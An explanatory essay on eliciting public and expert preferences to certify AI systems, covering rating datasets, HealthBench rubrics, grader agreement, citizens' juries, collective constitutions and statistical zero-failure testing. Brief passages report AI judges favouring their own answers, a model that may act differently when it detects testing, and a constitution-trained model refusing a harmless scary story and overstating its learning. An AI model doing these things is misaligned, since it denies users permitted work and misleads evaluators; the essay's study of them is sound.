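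*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), an early attempt to record who was rating, recruited 1,500 English-speaking people through online work platforms and linked every rating to the rater's profile. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data, participants in 75 countries first answered questions about their background and values. They then wrote their own opening message and rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider hid its scale of 1 to 100 so that people would not fix on particular numbers. They continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. For Britain and the United States, PRISM includes samples of 300 people matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. The participants from other countries cannot be taken to represent their countries' populations.

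*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset that goes further than PRISM in three ways. About 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English. The median participant completed 26 conversations, against six in PRISM, which makes it easier to tell a person's steady tastes from passing ones. And at least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same prompt. On Arena, visitors ask their own questions, so a split vote between two models may come from differences among the voters or among the questions.

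The dataset's creators also generated sets of deliberately different answers, because they had found that language models tend to give answers so similar that choices between them reveal little about how people's values differ. The Moral Machine had a related fault, since it lacked a "treat equally" option.

### Rubrics with visible weights

Some questions need expert judges rather than the public. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on health conversations against criteria written by physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it includes 5,000 conversations and involved 262 physicians in 60 countries. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians review sample answers, describe what a good answer would contain and identify ways to fail, and researchers turn this into a rubric, a list of criteria for each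 conversation. In HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinical work, each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, as Onyeije (2026) explains in teaching slides for clinicians. Negative points are for unsafe or harmful behaviour. A language model then decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

Here is an invented rubric for grading a reply to a message from someone with crushing chest pain. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available.

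| Criterion | Points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 | met | not met |
| Explains the possible causes in plain language | +6 | not met | met |
| Asks how long the pain has lasted | +4 | not met | met |
| Suggests waiting until morning | −9 | not met | not met |
| Score | | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |

The two answers tie because, with these weights, a clear explanation and a sensible question make up for leaving out the ambulance. Any physician who reads the rubric can object and ask for the 10 to be raised to 30. If visitors to Arena had preferred Answer 2, their votes would not have shown how much the missing ambulance counted, or whether the voters noticed it was missing. Li and colleagues' method can recover some of the hidden weights behind a vote, but only for features that somebody has thought to measure. A single fitted score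 also hides disagreement between voters, as the results on the Borda count and distortion showed.

HealthBench Professional also penalizes long answers. An answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so one of 4,000 characters loses about 6 points out of 100. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that in April 2026 GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 without it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and answers by physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. By July, the highest score on LLM Reference's online tracker, *HealthBench Professional*, was 60.5, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are low partly by design. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples come from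 physicians who were trying to expose weaknesses. It also notes that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it.

### How well do the graders agree?

Knowing a criterion's weight is of little use if graders cannot agree on whether an answer meets the criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on the original HealthBench test. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

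Agreement of 77.5% sounds better than it is. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two who gave that answer at random, at that rate, would still agree on about 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

(0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36.

This is approximate, since a few cases had more than two graders. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians agreed slightly less often, on 75.6% of items, yet kappa was 0.51. Chance agreement there was therefore only about 50%.

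Accuracy likewise makes a model grader look better than it is, since one that marked every criterion as met would be right 77% of the time. Researchers therefore often use macro F1, which scores a grader separately on the "met" and "not met" judgments and averages the two. That grader would get 0.87 on the first and 0 on the second, for an average of 0.44. GPT-4.1, which graded the original HealthBench, got 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

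Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict or lenient they were, explained just 2.4% of the variation in judgments, while 82% was specific to the case or unexplained. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over borderline ones, much as people in the kidney study contradicted themselves mainly when two options were nearly tied. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, but real medical uncertainty had no such effect. Supplying the missing context should therefore help, though Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that such gaps account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

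A certifier that wants to use a model as a grader needs a rule for accepting it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians grade 159 answers without seeing one another's judgments or the AI grader's. The grader was acceptable if its macro F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' own, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. The second condition is flawed because a smaller study gives a wider interval, which makes it easier for the grader to qualify. A better rule would require the bottom of the interval to lie above a fixed minimum. All the answers also came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a grader may do worse on answers written in another style.

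An AI judge may be especially prone to favoring its own style. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than humans choose them. To counter this, *JHealthBench-L* adds another grader's ranking whenever the first grader comes from the same developer as a model under test.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Human ratings are most usable as a standard when the question is narrow and the raters are able to answer it. If raters are asked "Which answer is better?", one may judge accuracy and another tone, a problem that "Does it tell the user to call an ambulance?" avoids. Patients can judge whether an explanation is clear, but they usually can't judge whether a dose is right. Published results should include how often raters agreed, corrected for chance, with separate figures for borderline cases if the pass mark depends on them. Raters should commit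 to a judgment before they see an AI's suggestion. Otherwise some will follow it, and the agreement between human and AI will partly measure how persuasive the AI was.

Human ratings can be wrong even when the raters agree. Ten physicians who had all learned the same outdated rule, for example, would give the same wrong verdict when they applied it. Agreement shows that ratings are reliable, meaning that another rater would probably give the same verdict. To show that ratings are also valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure, a certifier needs evidence from outside the ratings.

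The physicians' score of 43.7 could mean that the best AI systems now give better medical answers than doctors do, or that the rubrics favour thorough written replies, which doctors rarely have to produce. OpenAI has some separate evidence for the first interpretation. In 3,500 reviews, a panel of physicians compared answers directly and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other physicians. But both tests judged text, and neither followed patients to see whether they sought care in time or took the right medicine.

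OpenAI also says its network of physicians helps shape both how ChatGPT responds and how the company evaluates those responses. As with eye-screening software, a certifier that relied on the same physicians would share their mistakes, so it should recruit its own.

### Votes and rubrics in a certificate

Votes could support a modest claim in a certificate, such as that a representative sample of users found a system at least as helpful as a named older one. That would be useful for a customer-service chatbot, but votes can't support a claim that a system is accurate or safe. An Arena score alone also can't show that a system meets a minimum standard, because the scores are relative, and adding the same number to all of them would leave the expected win rates unchanged.

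A physician's rubric comes closer to a standard, because it states what a good answer must contain. But its total score makes a poor pass mark, because clear explanation can offset a serious failure, as it did when the two chest-pain answers tied. Averages across conversations have the same weakness. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower, and that models remained unreliable at recognising emergencies and asking for missing context. A certifier could use the total to compare systems and set separate limits for the few failures that clear explanation should not offset. For the chest-pain question, the limit would be a maximum share of conversations in which the system fails to mention an ambulance, counting only those where physicians agree that the user needs one.

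## Can members of the public write the criteria?

Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, so the rubrics reflect what physicians think a good answer needs. A blind patient might have added that the answer should make sense through a screen reader. A survey with fixed options would reveal this only if its designers had already thought of it, because respondents can only weigh the features listed. To learn what the public thinks an evaluation should measure, organisers have to let people propose criteria, or at least question the ones they are given.

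Getting from a proposal to a score takes several steps, and each can lose part of what people meant.

| Step | What can get lost |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | People without the time, internet access or interest to take part |
| Information | Concerns that no briefing or witness raises |
| Discussion | The views of quieter participants |
| Voting | Concerns that matter greatly to a few people |
| Writing the principle | Differences between statements that staff merge |
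| Writing the test item | Parts of the principle that no item covers |
| Scoring | Distinctions that the grader doesn't notice |

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) point out that participants are usually involved only at the end, to rate a system's outputs. They argue that people can help define what a test should measure without understanding how engineers will later build it.

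### Two juries on accuracy and explanations

In a citizens' jury, a small group that resembles the population hears expert witnesses for several days and then gives a verdict on a policy question. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two juries of 18 people each, which met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The juries considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate.

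The organisers picked the 36 jurors from 451 applicants to match the English population on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to match a national survey on how comfortable people were with automated decisions. Each juror received £500 for the five days. Some witnesses gave neutral accounts and others argued for a position. On the third and fourth days, the jurors discussed four uses of AI in small groups and voted anonymously for one of three systems.

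| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Job recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

Large majorities of jurors chose the most accurate system for both medical uses. They reasoned that accuracy saves lives and that a patient mainly needs to know that a matching kidney exists, not how the system found it. In recruitment and criminal justice, an explanation could show a rejected applicant or an offender what to change. Jurors also worried more about biased data in those two areas.

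Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that rules on explanations should differ between fields. The jurors' votes support this, but the kinds of witnesses also differed between fields. On the medical uses, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke patients, while the witnesses on the other two uses were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts. Some jurors might have voted differently if they had also heard from a rejected job applicant.

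The two juries voted alike except on recruitment. Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the middle one. A regulator that had held only the Coventry jury would have reported a clear public preference.

The medical verdicts also conflict with the Danish survey by Ploug and colleagues, whose average respondent would probably choose a system that explains itself over a more accurate one that doesn't. The jurors' five days of discussion may explain the difference, but so may the country, the urgency of a stroke or the choice of witnesses. They voted on each use only after discussing it, so the results can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

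The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which helped fund the juries, used their findings in guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute. In it, the two bodies tell organisations to be transparent and accountable, consider their context and reflect on the effects of their systems. This advice is compatible with the juries' votes, but an assessor could not score a system against it.

### Models that vote for their makers

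In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had people build the decision rule themselves. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff matched donations with recipients by hand, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The new rule had to balance the recipients' needs against the volunteers' driving time.

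The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together). Earlier interviews with stakeholders had supplied the factors, such as travel time, local poverty and the time since an organisation last received food. Over the course of a year, participants went through three stages:

1. They compared 40 to 50 random pairs of recipients, and a computer fitted a weighted sum to their choices.
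2. They wrote their own scoring rule by giving points to each factor. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update the fitted model.
3. They looked at graphs of both models, went through cases where the two disagreed, and chose the one that represented them better.

Fifteen people finished all three stages. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose the rule they had written. On 50 new pairs, the fitted models predicted 83% of people's answers on average, and the handwritten rules predicted 78%.

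Writing a rule and comparing pairs brought out different priorities. One staff member stressed income and poverty in her rule, but gave more weight to travel time when comparing pairs, which reminded her of her daily work. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing a rule that size should not matter. This is some evidence that reflection can change views and make them more consistent, but it comes from interviews without a comparison group, and nobody checked whether the new views lasted.

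For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. Participants also chose how much of the vote each group should get, on average giving staff 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The study had only three staff members, so each of their models has about 15% of the vote, five times as much as the model of each person from a recipient organisation.

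Lee and colleagues simulated the rule on 1,760 past donations. The share going to the least-served half of the recipients rose from about 5% under the staff's actual decisions to about 20% under the rule. The rule also sent more food to poorer areas and cut the median trip from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. A simulation can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips. This one also doesn't show that participation caused the improvement. Donations had been uneven partly because staff tended to remember the organisations they had served recently, and any algorithm that considers every recipient would correct that. A fair test of participation would have included a rule that developers wrote alone.

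Lee and colleagues also suggest using the individual models to audit algorithms. A certifier could check how highly each participant's model ranks the choices made by another company's matching software, and report the results by group.

### Public rules for chatbots

A chatbot can go wrong in so many ways that its criteria have to cover far more than the eight or so factors involved in food donations. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI, asked Americans to propose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the results became a "constitution", a list of principles that guides a model's training. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a later exercise about the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

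| | Public constitution (2023) | Model Spec exercise (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 US adults | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries |
| Task | Vote on statements about AI behaviour and add new ones | Rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, give reasons and write rubric items |
| Match with the company's text | About 50% of concepts overlapped | About 80% agreement with an AI model applying the text |
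| Outcome | An experimental model trained on the public's principles | Some changes to the text, with others deferred or rejected |

The 50% comes from comparing the topics of two lists, and the 80% from comparing rankings of particular answers, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI's document was closer to public opinion.

For the public constitution, the organisers supplied 21 example statements and participants contributed 1,127. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, 275 remained. One rejected statement was that the AI should be up to date with all current events. A list of training principles can't bring this about, but an evaluation could easily test for it, so a certifier should go back to the unfiltered statements.

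Software then sorted the voters into two opinion groups. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other, and it needed about 0.723 to enter the constitution. A statement with 86% and 85% agreement would score 0.731 and be included. One with 95% and 76% has the same average but would score 0.722 and be left out. The team chose the cut-off to give the public constitution as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own, 95, which they thought would make training more likely to succeed.

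*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The multiplication gives some protection, since a statement fails if more than about 28% of either group withholds agreement. But like Community Notes, the process can miss the objections of a small group that doesn't vote together on most statements, such as people with a rare disability.

The score also favours statements that are too vague to dispute. Under one principle, the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities". Participants could not agree on whether an AI should put the common good or individual rights first, so neither statement got in. A certifier needs help with such conflicts, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

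Researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility than Anthropic's. The models did about equally well in language and maths, human raters noticed little difference between them, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Some principles had unintended effects. One favoured the "least scary" response, and the model refused to write a scary story when asked. Another favoured responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, that model claimed to become smarter with more data, while the other model correctly replied that it did not learn from experience. The researchers had picked prompts likely to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often such effects occur.

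OpenAI avoided some of the vagueness by asking people about concrete answers instead of principles. It had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People's preferences differed from the model's rankings mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The model had already been trained on human preferences, so part of its 80% agreement with people may come from that training. Having it rank the answers without the Model Spec would show how much the document adds to the agreement.

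OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. A reasoning model suggested changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to people's, while a researcher read the responses and drafted other changes. In one conversation, the researcher realised that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Internal reviewers then decided which proposals to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the changes covered the guidelines on political content.

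Participants did not discuss the questions with each other in either exercise, so neither project can show what deliberation adds. Huang and colleagues say that discussion could have produced a more reflective result.

### From a principle to a test item

One principle in the public constitution began as three statements: that AI should be "adaptable, accessible and flexible" to people with disabilities, that it should be accessible to them, and that it should be understanding of them. The team merged these and reworded the result in the form that training required, as an instruction to pick the answer "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities".

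That wording compares two responses. If both are useless to a blind person, the model can follow the principle by choosing the slightly less useless one. A test needs a minimum standard, which the participants were not asked to set.

The disability category of the bias benchmark came closest to testing this principle, and the public's model improved noticeably there. The benchmark describes situations with too little information and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. For example, the model might read that a wheelchair user and another man applied for a job, then have to answer which of them was unreliable. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model could get every such item right and still give a disabled user advice they can't use, such as telling a blind user to check whether the light on her router is green.

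An item closer to the participants' words could be a message from a user who says that she is blind and that her internet connection has stopped working. The answer passes if it does both of these things:

- It gives at least one way to check the connection without looking at the router's lights.
- It offers a next step that she can take without a sighted helper.

A system's score would be the share of such requests that it passes. If it passed 170 out of 200, it would score 85%.

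This invented item still leaves out part of the principle. It covers blindness but not deafness or dyslexia, and it doesn't check whether the answer is understanding toward the user. The rule also fails an answer that sensibly asks which router she has before giving advice. The people who proposed the principle could spot such problems if the evaluator showed them the item with a few passing and failing answers.

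In most cases, nobody has checked whether models follow the principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely models trained on a constitution follow its individual principles. Huang and colleagues say their own tests did not examine this either.

### Tests that communities write

Johnson and colleagues used public input to test AI systems rather than to train them. They held hour-long online workshops with blind and partially sighted people in Britain and with current and former residents of two Indian states, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants explained how AI-generated images should and should not show objects from their own lives, such as a guide cane, a snake boat or a traditional drum. The researchers turned these answers into rubrics for an AI judge that can process images.

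For pictures of a person with a guide cane, for instance, a rubric could require that the cane be a realistic length and that the person hold it in a usable position. Someone who uses a cane would notice a mistake that most raters would miss. An AI judge may also miss it, because its training data may have included few correct pictures. Johnson and colleagues report several limitations of such judges. Before automating a rubric, an evaluator should therefore compare the judge's verdicts with those of community members on each criterion.

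Since the public constitution, the Collective Intelligence Project has developed Weval, a platform that lets people such as doctors and teachers write tests for AI models in their own field. According to Weval's documentation, the platform scores answers with AI-judged rubrics, measures of similarity in meaning and simple text matching. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes how the organisation also turns wishes from its Global Dialogues, a series of public discussions about AI, into Weval tests, and reports that AI labs and governments have already used the organisation's work.

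Anyone can rerun such a test on the next model, so it is more useful to a certifier than a list of principles. But a developer whose model does badly on Weval has no obligation to fix the model.

### Participation without power

The main argument for public involvement is that it makes criteria more legitimate. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that a value-alignment process should not give any party an arbitrary advantage. People who dislike the outcome of such a process may still accept it. Participants in WeBuildAI said that involving several groups made the algorithm fairer, but they had helped to build it, so their approval doesn't show what everyone else thinks. Eight of them also came to view the nonprofit more favourably or with more sympathy, which an organisation could want even if it didn't intend to change anything.

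Critics also ask who gets to take part. Of the 36 jurors, 32 had answered an advert on a job website. All but one of the food-rescue participants were white, and none were clients of the food pantries. Lee and colleagues reply that clients rarely know how the food reaches them, that pantry staff could speak for them, and that the nonprofit had no contact details for clients. They plan to include clients in later work. People could contribute to the public constitution only if they had recently both read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family. Huang and colleagues reply that pilots without this filter had produced poor data and that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but the filter required much more than having heard of it.

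Oman (2025), in *Assuring Inclusive AI*, warns that reviewers who accept only large representative samples and trials exclude small participatory studies, and with them the views of people whom researchers already neglect. The right sample depends on the purpose. One blind person is enough to point out that a test doesn't cover screen readers, but deciding how much weight screen-reader support should get relative to other criteria takes a much broader group.

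Organisers also control the agenda. The jurors could choose between three automated systems for criminal justice but could not choose a human decision, although one juror doubted that AI could judge whether someone might reoffend. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the first collective decision should be whether to use AI at all. They also want the public to decide how much each group's preferences count, for example through a council with expert advisers. Huang and colleagues gave participants example statements for the public constitution. They reply that these probably mattered little among 275 statements, and that participants in pilots without examples had been confused.

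The most serious objection is that organisers can ignore the result. OpenAI says its reviewers had to consider risks that participants could not see, such as large-scale political manipulation, and that participants judged answers without weighing one principle against another. Those are good reasons to reject some proposals, but the company is still judging criticism of its own rules. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the rules that override the others. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people may tire of consultations that lead to nothing.

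*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a way to give participants real power, in which citizens vote on how much weight each area of spending gets before an algorithm divides a public budget. A certifier could similarly promise to test every criterion that passes an agreed vote, and to publish its reasons if it drops one because it is unlawful or impossible to measure.

The certifier should also let participants check the finished test items. The jury researchers did not ask jurors to confirm their summary of the jurors' reasons, and OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals. In WeBuildAI, people saw how their models would decide realistic cases before letting the models vote for them, and a third of those who finished chose their own version over the computer's.

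## How can testing show that an elicited standard is met?

Patients and physicians may want a medical chatbot to tell people with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. To certify that it does, someone has to turn that wish into a standard with a measurable condition, a tolerated failure rate and a confidence level. For example, the standard could require a test to show with 95% confidence that the chatbot fails to mention an ambulance in at most 1% of the conversations in which physicians agree that the user needs one. A chatbot with a true failure rate above 1% would then have at most a 5% chance of passing.

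*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) divides certification into two stages. A public authority first sets the tolerated failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to, which is a value judgment. A statistical test then puts an upper limit on the system's true failure rate. Stated preferences belong in the first stage. They can also help set the confidence level, which determines how often a bad system gets a certificate by luck.

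### Passing every test

Suppose that the chatbot passes every test. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of n passes in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, this probability first falls below 5% after 299 tests:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495.

A clean run of 299 independent tests therefore supports a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same figure. For other rates, the number of tests is

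n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is roughly 3/p. A rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 tests. Medical researchers know the shortcut as the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which nobody had a suspected side effect. With n participants, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n.

A certifier can also allow a few failures, but must then run more tests. In each row of the table, a system with a true failure rate above 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

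| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The zero-failure test needs the fewest trials but often rejects good systems. A chatbot that fails half as often as the standard allows would still fail the test 78% of the time. How much it matters to turn away a good system also depends on people's preferences, which a survey about pass marks could measure.

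The certifier has to choose a row before testing starts. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with systems trained by trial and error, suggests starting with a small test and extending it only while a pass still looks feasible. That saves money, but a certifier who checks after every batch and stops at the first good result gives a bad system several chances to pass. Some confidence bounds remain valid however often the certifier checks. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses such bounds and reports that they raise the number of tests by only a small factor.

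Testing alone is not a practical way to show very low failure rates. According to Levy and Perl, aviation requires a function such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion hours. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a failure. It suggests instead proving mathematically that a program handles most inputs correctly and sampling only the rest. Levy and Perl point out that exact proofs become impractical for neural networks with more than a few thousand neurons.

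A tool called RoMA estimates the chance that a network will fail when an input changes slightly. It makes small random changes to the input, records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer for each change, and fits a normal curve to these figures. On collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, the results were within 1% of an exact count. But the curve does not fit every kind of data, and the method does not cover deliberate attacks. Estimates of very rare failures also depend on the far end of the curve, where there are few or no observations to check it against.

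Even a test without a single failure may do little to distinguish a good system from a bad one. Kaur considers AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to complete the set without a failure as one that fails 1% of the time, but a model that fails 0.05% of the time is only 1.3 times as likely to do so as one that fails 0.1% of the time.

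### When use differs from the test

All these figures assume that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use and that the grader notices every failure.

Tests are not independent when many of them are variations on one case. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), on laser-based object detection, therefore counts independent units, each a single frame or a whole recorded sequence, and requires the minimum number for each test condition separately. Suppose that 300 chest-pain messages are really 30 situations in ten wordings each, and that the chatbot treats the ten wordings alike. If it passes them all, it has passed only 30 independent tests, which support a failure rate of at most 9.5%, rather than the 1% that 300 would support.

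The measured failure rate also depends on the mix of test cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot fails on 0.5% of messages in English and 20% of messages in Polish. If 1% of the test messages are in Polish and the rest are in English, it fails on 0.7% of the test. In a clinic where 20% of the messages are in Polish, its failure rate would be 4.4%. As with Arena's voters, a larger sample with the same mix would not correct this. The certificate should state the languages, users and tasks it covers, and the certifier should test important groups separately.

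If the grader overlooks half of all failures, 299 apparent passes support a failure-rate limit of 2% instead of 1%. This is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also addresses how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for side effects in a trial.

Developers may also adjust a system in order to pass the test, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) suggests assuming that they have. Screening software can pass any test for missed cancers by flagging everyone, so the standard also needs a limit on false alarms. Repeated attempts also make it easier for a bad system to pass. A system just above the tolerated failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing a single test, but if its developer submits 20 equally bad variants and each faces a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

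A language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and more tests of the same kind do not solve this problem. Kaur argues that skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In an illustrative case, a team can make an unsafe model misbehave 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failed attempt by that team is then about as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 clean results from a list on which the unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time and the safe one 0.05%. This comparison requires knowing the team's success rates, which means testing the team on models whose safety is already known.

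### Algorithms that can decline to answer

The doctor who refuses any system that misses more than 5% of cancers can easily write that rule as a limit. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build such limits into the training of a system. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Each limit has the form

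Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a(D) is the solution that algorithm a produces from it, and g measures the unwanted behaviour. A positive g means there is too much of that behaviour. For the doctor, g is the share of cancers missed minus the 5% limit. If δ is 0.05, the algorithm must have at most a 5% chance of returning a solution that breaks that limit.

1. The user states one or more limits and a δ for each.
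2. The algorithm splits the data into two parts.
3. Using one part, it picks a single candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the safety test.
4. The safety test uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The split is necessary because the candidate may look good on the first part of the data by luck, as the best of many chatbot variants may on Arena.

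Suppose that the safety data contain 200 cancers and the candidate misses four of them, or 2%. With Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools Thomas and colleagues use, the upper bound on the miss rate is

0.02 + √( ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 200) ) ≈ 0.107.

That is well above 5%, so the algorithm returns no solution. With 2,000 cancers and 40 misses, the bound is 4.7% and the candidate passes. An exact bound for yes-or-no outcomes would be 4.5% with only 200 cancers. Hoeffding's inequality gives a higher bound because it also covers measures that can take any value within a fixed range. A certifier should therefore state which bound it will use, since the choice can determine whether a system passes.

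Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The researchers configured two Seldonian methods to keep the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with approximately 95% probability, and both did. In a related test, they predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian methods reliably satisfied all five, while each of two existing fairness methods violated at least one.

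In a simulation of insulin treatment for a person with diabetes, a standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm kept the existing treatment until the data supported a change, and in 200 trials it never made low blood sugar more common. By the rule of three, 200 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%.

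Thomas and colleagues state that the method does not prevent harms the user never thought of, so it depends on first finding out what people care about. Their later research has broadened what a user can limit. The insulin experiment bounded an average, while UMass' *AI Safety Research* lists a 2021 paper on bounding how much a policy's results vary. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a system that someone else has already trained, which is usually what a certifier receives. The certifier can still run the safety test on fresh data and use "not shown" as a verdict, which would mean that the evidence is insufficient, not that the system has been shown to be bad.

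### When the preferences are uncertain too

A test can measure a system precisely and still leave the verdict open, because the weights are uncertain. In the cancer example, classifier A catches 25 more ill people than B but raises 160 more false alarms. With a weight of w on true positives and 1 − w on true negatives, A scores higher when

25w > 160(1 − w), or w > 160/185 ≈ 0.865.

*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) also describes the ten-person user study, in which two subjects had weights of 0.859 and 0.875, on either side of 0.865. But the search had only narrowed their weights to 0.844–0.875 and 0.859–0.891. Both ranges contain 0.865, so neither person's answers are enough to tell which classifier is better for them.

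The 0.865 is also uncertain, because the figure of 25 comes from only 100 ill people. If A catches everyone that B catches, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 17 to 33, so the flip weight could be between 0.83 and 0.90. Four of the ten subjects have weights well outside that range, two on each side, so their verdicts stay the same. For the other six, a larger test and more questions would both help settle the verdict.

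The calculation assumes that people judge by a weighted sum. Under the curved metrics that Hiranandani and colleagues developed, the relative weight of misses and false alarms changes with the error rates, so no single flip weight applies to every pair of classifiers.

With more than two metrics, a certifier can try many sets of weights. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, draws weights at random, ranks the models by their weighted sums and counts how often each model comes first. The user can make the draws favour some metrics and control how much the weights vary. On TrustLLM, which scored 21 language models that are now old on six aspects of trustworthiness, GPT-4 came first in 45% of neutral draws, and only five models ever came first. Favouring robustness raised GPT-4's share to 94%, while favouring privacy put Llama-2 first in 88% of draws.

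The share of first places suits a buyer better than a certifier. The model ERNIE had the second-highest average score on TrustLLM but never came first in the neutral draws. Steinle acknowledges that the method may penalise models that often come second. A certifier could instead calculate the share of draws in which a system reaches the pass mark.

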